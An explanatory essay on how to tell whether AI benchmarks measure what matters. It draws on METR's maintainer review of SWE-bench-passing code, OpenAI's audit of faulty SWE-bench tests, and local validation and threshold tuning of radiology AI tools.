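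The evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares test results with a decision that matters to the people who will use the code.

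The maintainers' decisions were also an imperfect standard. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers approved only 68 percent of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68 percent. If maintainers approved 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50 percent.

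OpenAI also found faulty tests in the benchmark. It audited 27.6 percent of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so faulty tests could account for much of the remaining 19.1 percent.

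Correcting those tests would make the scores more accurate but would not show whether maintainers wanted the code. Similarly, biopsies can correct the labels used to score a mammogram tool, but only a trial in a clinic can show whether radiologists who use the tool find more cancers. A team that hears "we don't trust this benchmark" should ask whether people think the labels are wrong or the benchmark measures the wrong thing before paying for better labels.

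A test that accurately measures the right thing can still fail to predict how well a model will work in another workplace. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* reports that staff in a Swedish hospital considered it vital to check a tool on the hospital's own past cases. The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics recommends the same check in *ESR Essentials*, using data that the developer did not use and that reflect the hospital's equipment and patients. OpenAI runs a similar check on language models by replaying past conversations.

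A local check does not need to be very large. Suppose a developer reports 95 percent accuracy and a hospital wants to know if the tool is only 90 percent accurate on its own patients. The hospital could test 200 random cases with reliable labels, and investigate further if the tool makes 16 or more errors. A 95 percent accurate tool would make that many errors about 4 percent of the time, and a 90 percent accurate tool about 86 percent of the time.

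If the tool does worse than promised, the hospital still has to find out why. The managers who tried the bone-age tool could have asked their two radiologists to label 100 of the developer's X-rays without seeing the original labels. If their labels had differed greatly from the developer's, that would have suggested that the two groups judged bone age by different standards. If the labels had matched closely but the tool had still done worse on the hospital's own X-rays, the cause would more likely have been the hospital's patients or equipment.

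The remedy depends on the answer. If the hospital and developer use different standards, the hospital has to choose one before it can score the tool. If a tool that flags disease raises too many alarms on local patients, the hospital may be able to change the tool's alarm threshold. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting thresholds where needed and continuing to monitor the tool. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more disease, so the hospital should choose the threshold using one set of cases and test it on another.
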